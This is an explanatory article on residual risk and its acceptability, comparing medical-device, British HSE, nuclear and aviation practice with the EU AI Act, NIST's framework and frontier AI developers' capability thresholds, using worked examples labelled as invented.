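# Residual risk and its acceptability in AI risk management

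## What is residual risk, and how do other industries decide that it is acceptable?

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For example, a car with good brakes, airbags and a sober driver can still kill someone. No useful product is free of risk, so whoever releases one has decided, openly or not, that the residual risk is small enough. Engineers, regulators and courts have worked on this decision for decades in medicine, nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry, and more recently in AI. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable, and the companies that build the most capable models now make a similar judgement before a release. Both the law and the companies took much of their vocabulary from the older industries.

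### Risk before and after safeguards

Safety engineers treat risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971, defines risk this way. A safeguard can reduce either the probability or the severity. For example, a guard over a saw blade makes an injury less likely, while a helmet makes a crash less harmful but no less likely. The standard defines residual risk as the risk that remains after such measures have been taken.

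*Inherent risk* is the risk before any safeguard. The term comes from auditing, where it means the chance that a company's accounts contain a serious misstatement, ignoring any internal checks that might catch it. Enterprise risk management, which covers anything that might disrupt an organisation's plans, also uses the term. Product-safety standards can work without it. ISO 14971 does not define inherent risk, and its introduction uses "inherent degree of risk" to mean the risk that remains *after* reduction, which is close to the opposite of the auditors' meaning.

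ISO 31000, the general risk management standard for organisations of any kind, also covers residual risk. An organisation chooses a treatment for a risk, carries it out, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation treats the risk again. Safety engineers follow the same process but define risk more narrowly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses, whereas safety-oriented standards confine it to harm. A missed sales target is a risk only under the ISO 31000 definition. The British Standards Institution considers ISO 31000 unsuitable for managing risks in product development until it has been adapted to the product (*Relation of BS EN ISO 14971 with other standards*).

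A fair objection to inherent risk is that it is hypothetical, because hardly any system exists without safeguards. An analyst could imagine a chemical plant without relief valves, then without alarms, then without trained operators, then with thinner pipes. Each step raises the estimated risk, and there is no obvious place to stop. An analyst who wants a product to look well controlled can therefore start from an unrealistically high estimate of inherent risk and credit the safeguards with the reduction.

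The usual reply is that comparing inherent with residual risk shows how much depends on the safeguards. Suppose workers at two plants face the same yearly risk of death, 1 in 20,000. Without the main protective system, the risk would be 1 in 15,000 at the first plant, where the process is mild, and 1 in 500 at the second. A failure of that system would multiply the risk by 40 at the second plant, which therefore has much more reason to test and maintain it. This seems a good reply, but it supports only a comparison with *named* safeguards removed, which is narrower than the usual definition of inherent risk and which an engineer has some hope of estimating. It gives no reason to treat a large reduction from the inherent risk as evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

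### Medical devices: criteria first

ISO 14971, whose 2019 edition ISO confirmed in March 2025, sets out how to judge residual risk step by step. Top management first sets a policy for what counts as acceptable, drawing on regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of those affected. The manufacturer then uses that policy to derive risk acceptance criteria for the particular device and writes them into a plan. Someone who sees the results before setting the criteria will be tempted to adjust the criteria to fit. Having the criteria in the plan helps to keep the later evaluation objective, according to van Vroonhoven (2022) in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*.

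The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk. It requires manufacturers to have objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify them, so two makers of similar devices can both comply while accepting different risks, within the limits of local law.

Next the manufacturer describes the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, and estimates the probability and severity of harm from each. A chart can help, with severity from minor to fatal on one axis and probability from improbable to frequent on the other. Some cells mark negligible risks and others unacceptable ones. For risks in between, the manufacturer looks for further reductions. Van Vroonhoven warns against substituting the chart for the criteria, which must also reflect the applicable regulations and technical standards.

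After putting controls in place and checking that they create no new hazards, the manufacturer judges each residual risk against the criteria. If a risk fails, the manufacturer looks for further controls. If none are practicable, it may gather data and literature to find out whether the medical benefits outweigh the risk. If they do not, the manufacturer can only modify the device, restrict its use (for example by excluding vulnerable patients), or abandon development, as BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains.

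The last step is to judge the *overall residual risk*, meaning all the device's residual risks taken together. This total can be too high even when every individual risk has passed. Suppose a device has 200 independent ways of causing a serious injury, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per procedure, and the manufacturer's criterion accepts anything rarer than 1 in 50,000. All 200 risks pass, but together they injure about one patient in 500. Risks can also share a safeguard. BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* describes a single measure that controls two independent risks. If that measure fails, both risks return together, and an assessor who considered them one at a time could easily miss this.

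The 2019 edition therefore requires the manufacturer's plan to also include a method and criteria for judging the overall residual risk. These criteria can differ from those for individual risks. The manufacturer weighs the overall residual risk against the benefits of the intended use, and may do so with a team of experts from several fields. It then tells users about significant residual risks, such as reddened skin after radiation therapy. The standard gives no formula for combining different kinds of harm.

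European law also requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of medical devices *as far as possible*, and cost alone is not a reason to stop. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, recount what happened when the European Commission insisted on this duty. In 2010 the Commission objected that ISO 14971 allowed manufacturers to consider cost when judging risk, and the European edition of 2012 ruled this out. The bodies that certify devices reported that they were unsure where to stop, and some consultants advised clients to keep their economic reasoning in a separate document. The current regulation softens the duty slightly, since a reduction must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk, and certifiers now accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer has done enough. The episode suggests that the main effect of a duty with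 no stated stopping point is to make manufacturers hide their cost calculations. The first draft of the AI Act used the same wording.

### The British tolerability framework

British regulators put the stopping point in the open. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, first published its framework in 1988 for nuclear power stations. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to work hazards in general. The framework sorts risks into three regions, with these boundaries for an individual's risk of death per year:

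| Region | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable only if as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1 million | below 1 in 1 million |

An activity in the top region must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons for it to continue. An activity in the middle region may continue if the operator has taken every reasonably practicable measure. In the bottom region, HSE does not usually ask for more, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies.

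"Tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable" in this scheme. A risk is tolerable if society as a whole is willing to live with it to secure a benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, even if not everyone would agree to take it.

The lower boundary was set by comparison with everyday risk. An extra one in a million is tiny next to a person's risk of death from all causes, which is about 1 in 100 a year when averaged over a lifetime. HSE based the upper boundary on the activities that are hardest to control, and concedes that it rarely constrains activities in practice. Construction workers, for example, died at a rate of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000, far below the limit. Public concern, which average risks can fail to reflect, is more often the deciding factor. Gas incidents killed roughly 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is within the broadly acceptable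 range, but HSE still enforced the rules firmly, partly because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks.

HSE has a separate criterion for disasters. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the risk from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk to people living nearby, and ministers deemed it just tolerable after improvements. HSE therefore took a political decision about one place and applied it to comparable sites. It cautions that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

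HSE still relies on the framework and describes its principles as unaltered. The same concept is central to the decisions of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). HSE wrote the framework to explain how a regulator decides, not to guide companies, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry widely uses it.

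### Gross disproportion, with a worked example

Everything in the middle region turns on what "reasonably practicable" means. The Court of Appeal settled the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. The owner puts the risk on one side of the scale and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. Only a *gross disproportion* between them excuses the owner from acting, and it is for the owner to prove it. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a measure as soon as its cost exceeded its benefit. Here the measure has to cost several times its benefit. The pipeline operators' association UKOPA, summarising HSE's view in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), puts the test as a formula. A company may reject a measure if

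$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{benefit}} > \text{disproportion factor}$$

No court has fixed the factor by which a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit before the measure can be rejected. HSE gives no algorithm, only rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. To express the benefit in money, analysts use a value for preventing a fatality, which HSE put at about £1 million in 2001. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) updates that for inflation to about £2.5 million. A value of £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to lower their own risk of death by one in 100,000, not that £1 million is the price of a life.

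The following example is illustrative: the figures are invented, and it leaves out the discounting of future costs and benefits.

Suppose a site employs 1,000 workers. Without safeguards, each would face a 1 in 500 risk of death per year, which is well inside the unacceptable region and amounts to two expected deaths a year. The existing safeguards cut the risk to 1 in 20,000, which is in the tolerable region and amounts to 0.05 expected deaths a year. A further safeguard would halve the remaining risk for 20 years, averting 0.025 expected deaths a year, or 0.5 over its life. At £2 million per death averted, that benefit is worth £1 million. With a disproportion factor of 3, the employer must install the safeguard unless it costs more than £3 million.

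HSE normally starts the ALARP assessment from the current state of the employer's operations. The last step therefore doesn't use the inherent risk of 1 in 500, and the employer gets no credit for what earlier safeguards achieved.

The £3 million limit depends on the assumptions behind it. With UKOPA's inflated value and the factor of 10 that it recommends to pipeline companies, the employer has to pay up to £12.5 million for the same safeguard. Discounting at the effective rate of 1.5% that HSE gives for safety benefits lowers the original limit to about £2.6 million if the whole cost comes at the start. The estimate of risk matters most. If the true figure is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 20,000, the limit is £30 million.

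HSE therefore does not allow an ALARP case to rest on cost-benefit analysis alone, or to use that analysis to justify falling below established good practice. For most hazards, good practice determines which measures are required, and no calculation is done. Whether the particular company can afford a measure is also irrelevant.

### Nuclear power and aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges the risk from nuclear power against other risks that people already face. Its safety goals say that a power plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of generating electricity. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents that Americans generally face. Similarly,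 the risk of fatal cancer from a plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes (NRC, 1997).

Checking a plant against these objectives requires modelling how radioactive material would spread and whom it would reach. Regulators therefore also use a measure of an earlier stage of the accident, the *core damage frequency*, which is the estimated rate of accidents that severely damage the reactor's fuel. The goal is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A fleet of 100 reactors at exactly that level would average one such accident a century.

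That number is not one of the NRC's fundamental safety goals. The original policy statement set no goal for core damage frequency. In 1997 an advisory committee recommended making the 1 in 10,000 figure a fundamental goal, as a member recalled in a later meeting of the NRC committee. The commissioners rejected even a staff proposal to make preventing severe core damage a safety goal without a number. According to the NRC decision, they also told the staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits, so missing one does not in itself break the law.

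Aviation comes closer to setting a numerical limit. American and European certification rules for large aeroplanes require any catastrophic failure, typically one that destroys the aircraft and kills most of the people aboard, to be "extremely improbable". In their guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency interpret this as a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

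The European guidance explains how the limit of one in a billion flight hours was derived. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one system-caused accident in 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and they divided the target equally among them. Starting from a limit for the whole aircraft is meant to keep individually acceptable risks from adding up to an unacceptable total, though how well this works depends on the count of 100. The rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

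### What makes the numbers usable

Failure rates for aircraft systems and core damage rates for reactors are calculated, because no single aircraft system has been observed for a billion hours and core damage is too rare to count reactor by reactor. The calculations are credible because they draw on records that airlines and reactor operators have kept for decades of failures in pumps, valves, sensors and engines. The overall accident rate also gives a rough check on the result. HSE's comparisons of workplace risk likewise draw on national counts of deaths. Where such records are thin, HSE acknowledges that an estimate may be no more than a complex set of expert judgements, with a large margin of error.

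Records help only if the future resembles the past, and engineers in these industries mostly know why it should. Metal fatigues and seals leak in ways that physics explains and tests can reproduce. An engineer can trace which combinations of failures would lead to an accident, then use the measured rate of each failure to estimate how likely the accident is. The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that the failures are independent, which is one reason for a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

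The operator also does not make the final decision. HSE's inspectors can challenge a company's cost-benefit analysis, and a court can overrule both the company and HSE. A reactor needs a licence from the NRC, and an aircraft needs a certificate before it carries passengers. Operators find it harder to choose convenient assumptions when an outsider can refuse approval. This matters a great deal when the result is sensitive to those assumptions, as in the worked example, where a tenfold change in one estimate moves the answer by £27 million.

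When the estimate is too uncertain to use, the British framework calls for precaution. UKOPA tells pipeline operators not to leave out a measure just because they cannot assess its benefit well enough to say whether it is reasonably practicable. In a few cases regulators have gone further. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it is a potent carcinogen that turns readily from solid to vapour, and nobody could find a control that they were confident would work.

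## What do the EU AI Act and AI risk standards require of residual risk?

The AI Act takes its method from product safety law and much of its wording from the rules on medical devices. Its main requirements apply to *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, and AI used for hiring, credit assessment, policing and education. The *provider* is the company that develops such a system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system and ensure that the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable".

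Providers do not have to comply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### Article 9, step by step

Take software that scores applicants to a university, which counts as high-risk because it affects access to education. Suppose that 10,000 applicants a year deserve a place, 8,000 from the ethnic majority and 2,000 from a minority. The first version of the software wrongly fails 5% of the deserving majority applicants and 12% of the deserving minority applicants. (All figures in this example are invented.)

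The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, lists steps the provider must repeat for as long as the system exists. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system is used as intended. For the scoring software, these include wrongful rejection and discrimination. The provider must then estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as an admissions office letting the score decide everything. Once the system is on sale, the provider adds what it learns from monitoring. It adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, which matters here because many applicants are 17.

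Article 9(3) limits these requirements to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design and development, or through adequate technical information. The provider is therefore not responsible for a shortage of university places or a prejudiced interviewer. Read literally, the paragraph also excludes any risk that no reasonable design or warning could reduce, so nobody has to judge that risk acceptable. A provider could then defend a dangerous system by showing that it could not reasonably have reduced the danger. A court would probably avoid this result by reading the paragraph as excluding only matters outside the provider's control.

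Article 9(5) requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible". For the scoring software, that could mean training it on more records from minority applicants, or removing an input that stands in for ethnicity, such as postcode. For risks it cannot eliminate, the provider then adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate, such as having a human reader check every score close to the pass mark. Information for the deployer comes last, with training where appropriate, so the provider cannot easily use a warning to make up for bad design.

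Suppose these measures bring the error rates down to 4% and 7%. The software still wrongly fails 320 majority applicants and 140 minority applicants a year. The provider must now find that the residual risk of each hazard is acceptable and that the overall residual risk is too.

Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether residual risk is acceptable, or by what criterion. In practice the provider judges, because the duty falls on the provider. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that self-certification is the default under the Act, and this holds for software that scores applicants. An authority can challenge the provider's judgement once the system is on the market, but no regulator has to agree with it beforehand, whereas the NRC must agree before a reactor operates.

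### What the provider has to document

The neighbouring articles, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, set most of the documentation requirements. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training data for biases that are likely to lead to discrimination, and to take measures against them. Article 11 requires it to keep technical documentation that describes the risk management system, the tests and their results, and the AI system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the deployer will use it. Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer that state the level of accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. The rates of 4% and 7% would therefore appear in the provider's technical documentation, and very likely in the instructions for the university too.

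The Act leaves it to the provider to decide whether 7% is too high or a gap of three percentage points is too wide. Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. The software therefore passes if the provider set a maximum gap of three points, but fails if it set two. The provider must fix the threshold before testing, as makers of medical devices do, but it can still choose a generous one.

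Article 15 has a similar gap. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats the meaning of "appropriate" as an open question.

The 2021 proposal for the Act also required providers to tell users which residual risks they had accepted. The final Article 9 replaces that sentence with a reference to the information in Article 13. The university will learn much the same facts from the error rates, but the provider no longer has to tell it which risks it decided to accept. Neither version requires the provider to give this information to the applicants, who bear the risk.

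### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, a duty that had already caused trouble for makers of medical devices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino noted that the proposal was potentially stricter than the current medical device rules, because it copied the wording of those rules but left out their qualification about the balance of benefit and risk. They considered the duty unworkable because a provider could always take one more measure. They also found the proposal's reference to the "state of the art" close to circular, because it was unclear whether standards had to follow the state of the art or would determine it.

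Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the idea of reasonableness from negligence law. What is reasonable depends on how likely and severe a harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much less useful the precaution makes the activity. A provider therefore need not spend heavily to reduce a trivial risk, but a system may still be too dangerous for the benefit it offers even after every feasible reduction in risk. They took seriously the objection that courts already struggle with such trade-offs, and that engineers would have to make them before launch while working for a company that gains from the cheaper answer. They therefore wanted guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected.

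The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both proposed amendments in this direction. The legislators accepted about half of the ideas:

| Proposed change | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Identify only "reasonably foreseeable" risks (Parliament) | Adopted, alongside known risks |
| Cover only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate (Council) | Adopted in Article 9(3) |
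| Require "appropriate and targeted" measures (Parliament) | Adopted |
| Reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" (Parliament) | Adopted |
| Risks to be "reasonably judged" acceptable (Parliament) | "Reasonably" left out |
| Weigh measures against the system's benefits (Parliament) | Left out |
| Involve experts and outside stakeholders when relevant (Parliament) | Only in Recital 65, which guides interpretation but does not bind |

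The phrase "technically feasible" does not solve the problem if it is read literally. Suppose the provider could spend €2 million on additional records that would cut the error rate for minority applicants from 7% to 5% for the next five years. That would prevent 40 wrongful failures a year, or 200 in total, at a cost of €10,000 per failure prevented. Because the purchase is technically feasible, the provider would have to make it and then look for the next one, as under the old wording.

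Legal scholars have proposed more lenient readings. One is that the legislators allowed ordinary cost-benefit analysis when they deleted "as far as possible" and asked for "appropriate" measures. The provider would then have to buy the records only if preventing a wrongful failure is worth more than €10,000. Another is that the Act sets an ALARP standard, which excuses the provider only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3, the provider would have to buy the records if preventing a wrongful failure is worth more than about €3,300. The scholars are right that words elsewhere in the article leave room for cost, but Article 9 does not contain the test of gross disproportion that the ALARP reading needs. Applying either reading also requires a monetary value for the harm prevented. HSE has one for preventing a death, but there is no agreed figure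 for a university place lost to a faulty score.

It is just as unclear whether benefits count. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024), a paper supported by the technology industry group CCIA Europe, criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. Article 9 never mentions benefits, although "acceptable" is broad enough to include them, and supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated aims. Ignoring benefits can harm the people at risk. If the human readers whom the software replaces wrongly failed 9% of deserving minority applicants, rejecting the software for wrongly failing 7% would leave those applicants worse off.

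The final text meets one of Fraser and Bello y Villarino's concerns, because a provider that has reduced a risk as far as technically feasible must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the text does not explain how to make that judgment, which is where they most wanted regulators and the public to help.

### A European standard without a limit

A provider that wants more definite guidance would normally turn to a technical standard. The international standard ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts the general risk management standard ISO 31000 to AI. It adds a list of objectives that AI can affect, such as fairness and robustness, and a list of typical sources of risk, such as poor training data or a high level of automation. It also shows how risk management fits into each stage of a system's life.

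But ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance, not requirements, and it keeps the ISO 31000 definition of risk, which centres on the organisation's own objectives. A provider could follow it and treat the gap between 4% and 7% as a risk of lawsuits and lost customers. Good insurance might make that risk acceptable to the company without helping any of the 140 minority applicants whom the software wrongly fails.

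The Act concerns harm to people, so the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate standard at the Commission's request, through their joint AI committee, JTC 21. The draft, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), builds on product safety and excludes the management of risks that organisations themselves face. Its structure is close to that of ISO 14971, with a management policy on acceptability, criteria for individual residual risks, and separate criteria for the overall residual risk. The provider must set objective criteria, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

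iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces the draft's definitions, including that of acceptable risk: the level that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". The provider therefore sets the criteria, but is supposed to set them by society's values. To find out what those are, it can consult the people affected, which the draft describes as useful when defining the criteria. The draft also has an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights and another on the evidence behind acceptability criteria. Both are informative, meaning that they contain no requirements.

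The AI risk management standard is late, and CEN and CENELEC only sent the draft out for comment, a stage called the enquiry, in May 2026. The German public could comment until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards lists a publication date of 30 March 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the final formal vote if the enquiry has a positive outcome. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version, so the first edition may not include a firmer rule on acceptable risk even if someone asked for one.

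Publishing the standard has little legal effect until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, after which following it gives a presumption of compliance. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of support such as this standard, but the legislators chose fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. If the standard is delayed again, providers of stand-alone systems will have to comply with Article 9 from December 2027 without it. Even a cited standard would not settle whether 7% is acceptable for the university software, because the standard sets no acceptable levels.

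### Why rights do not fit a risk score

Like ISO 14971, the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. This definition works tolerably well for physical injuries, but much less well for discrimination.

Suppose the provider has an alternative version of the software that wrongly fails 6% of deserving applicants in both groups. It would wrongly fail 600 people a year, 480 in the majority and 120 in the minority, compared with 460 for the version with rates of 4% and 7%. If every wrongful failure is equally severe, the unequal version has a lower risk score based on probability and severity, even though the alternative treats the groups alike and wrongly fails fewer minority applicants.

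The provider could repair the score by giving more weight to errors that affect the minority. With a weight of $w$, the alternative scores better when

$$480 + 120w < 320 + 140w$$

which means that $w$ must be greater than 8. The choice of weight decides the result, and neither the Act nor the data supplies one. A provider that already prefers one version can easily find a weight to justify it.

Rights law also works differently from a risk score based on probability and severity. The draft standard distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. A violation of an absolute right is unlawful however rare it is. When a neutral-looking rule puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage, EU law requires the rule to pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The availability of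 an equally accurate version of the system with a smaller gap between groups would matter a great deal to that test, but the risk score does not account for it.

Measuring severity is also a problem, because the draft's definitions count an interference with a right as harm even if it causes no detriment. The draft's example is accessing another person's private information without consent. A provider that measures severity by the damage done would rate the severity of such a harm as zero.

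Protecting one right can also make another harder to protect. The provider needs to know or infer the applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive personal data, to discover the gap between 4% and 7%. Using less data would better protect their privacy but make the discrimination harder to find.

Measurement is still useful, since nobody could have found the gap without counting errors by group. But a provider's choice of what to count can hide the problem, even if its figures are accurate. This would happen if it reported only that the same software gives the right result for 95.4% of deserving applicants.

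### The American framework

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 9. Its best-known document on the subject is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in 2023 for voluntary use. The framework has four functions. *Govern* covers a company's policies, *map* the context of a system, *measure* the assessment of its risks, and *manage* the response to them.

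NIST's framework recommends more disclosure than Article 9 requires. NIST wants companies to document residual risks for both end users and "downstream acquirers", the organisations that buy a system or build on it. It reasons that this documentation makes the provider consider the risks fully and informs the people exposed to them. A company following the framework would tell the university which risks remain after its safeguards. The EU's 2021 proposal included this requirement, but legislators removed it.

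NIST declines to prescribe a risk tolerance, explaining that tolerance depends on the context and use, that laws and industry norms influence it, and that it changes over time. Companies are to determine and document their own. The framework can therefore help the maker of the scoring software rank its risks, but it leaves the acceptable error rate to the company, much as the AI Act does. However, an authority can enforce Article 9 against a provider whose judgement it finds indefensible, whereas NIST has no such power.

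NIST added a generative AI profile to its AI Risk Management Framework in 2024. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Removing them could make the framework less useful for finding a gap between ethnic groups, though the recommendation does not concern the treatment of residual risk.

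The NIST framework is more explicit than Article 9 about when to stop. If a system's risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises companies to safely stop developing and deploying it until they can manage the risk. Article 9 implies that a provider may not sell a system whose residual risk it cannot judge acceptable, but it does not require the provider to stop developing it. Under NIST's advice, however, the company that would have to stop also decides whether the risk is unacceptable.

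## How do developers of the most capable models decide that the remaining risk is acceptable?

People use the most capable general-purpose models, often called *frontier models*, for tasks that nobody listed in advance, so developers cannot count errors on one intended use, as the maker of the admissions software could. The harms developers fear most, such as help with a biological weapon, also have no accident record from which to estimate a rate. Most developers instead set thresholds for what a model can do, and then argue that their safeguards are strong enough for a model with those abilities.

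### The promise made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, had agreed to set limits on severe risks. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA, each company should define thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A company should keep developing and deploying a model only if it judges that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no safeguards can achieve that, it should not develop or deploy the model at all.

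This resembles the top region of the British framework, but without HSE's numbers. Companies may define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. They are supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend specific thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories, which range from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They advise companies to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because data on fast-changing models will be limited. They also want companies to prevent intolerable risks, not just reduce the damage afterwards. That seems right for harms that may be irreversible, but a rough threshold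 only helps if outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it.

The original 16 companies promised to publish their frameworks by a summit in France in February 2025. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), only twelve companies had done so by December 2025, so at least four of the original 16 had not.

### The EU Code of Practice

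The AI Act gives the Seoul promise some legal backing in Europe. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk specific to such models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out a procedure that providers can use to demonstrate compliance.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must show in some other way that it meets them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

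Under Measure 4.1 of the code, the provider defines *risk tiers* for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and defined by the model's capabilities, though the provider may also include other metrics, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. The provider then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable.

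The provider also has to leave a safety margin. Suppose a hypothetical provider sets a tier at a score of 60% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and its model scores 50%. If better prompting could add 6 points and improvements after the test another 6, the provider should treat the model as having reached the tier. The margin must also allow for the possibility that safeguards fail or users get around them, which a knowledge test cannot detect.

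The code asks only for an "appropriate" margin and gives no figure, because a precise one would be hard to justify. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, specified a sixfold buffer between its models and the next threshold. The company dropped the number a year later because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

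Measure 4.2 allows the provider to go ahead with developing or selling a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Because the rule covers development, it goes further than Article 9 does for high-risk systems.

But the provider writes the acceptance criteria. It must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain how they ensure that the risks are acceptable. The code does not define "acceptable", and it allows estimates expressed only in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". A provider with lenient criteria and a well-written justification could follow every step, although the AI Office might still object.

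Measure 7.3 may turn out to be more useful. It calls for the provider to compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. This is close to comparing residual with inherent risk. The comparison is less hypothetical than it would be for a chemical plant, because developers can test a model that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The AI Office can then see how much depends on the safeguards.

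### Why capability thresholds are a stand-in

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, set one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction. If a model reached this threshold, Anthropic had to apply specified protections against misuse and theft, which were meant to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels".

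The threshold measures only part of the risk. Let $N$ be the number of people a year who try to use a model for a mass-casualty attack, $f$ the fraction of them whom the safeguards fail to stop, and $u$ the amount by which the model's help raises their chance of success. The expected number of additional attacks a year is

$$N \times f \times u$$

With invented figures of 100 people, a safeguard failure rate of 2% and an increase ($u$) of one percentage point, the result is 0.02 attacks per year, or one in 50 years. A capability test mainly helps estimate $u$. If 1,000 people try instead of 100, or if the safeguards fail against 20% instead of 2%, the risk rises tenfold but the test result stays the same.

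Developers use capability thresholds anyway because they can test a model's abilities before release, while they can only guess at $N$. The thresholds also give them time to prepare safeguards. These are good reasons to use a capability threshold as a trigger, but they don't make it a limit on residual risk. Safeguards can stop a model from helping an attacker, but they don't remove the ability, so adding them cannot bring the model back below the threshold. The developer therefore needs a second standard for deciding when the safeguards are good enough.

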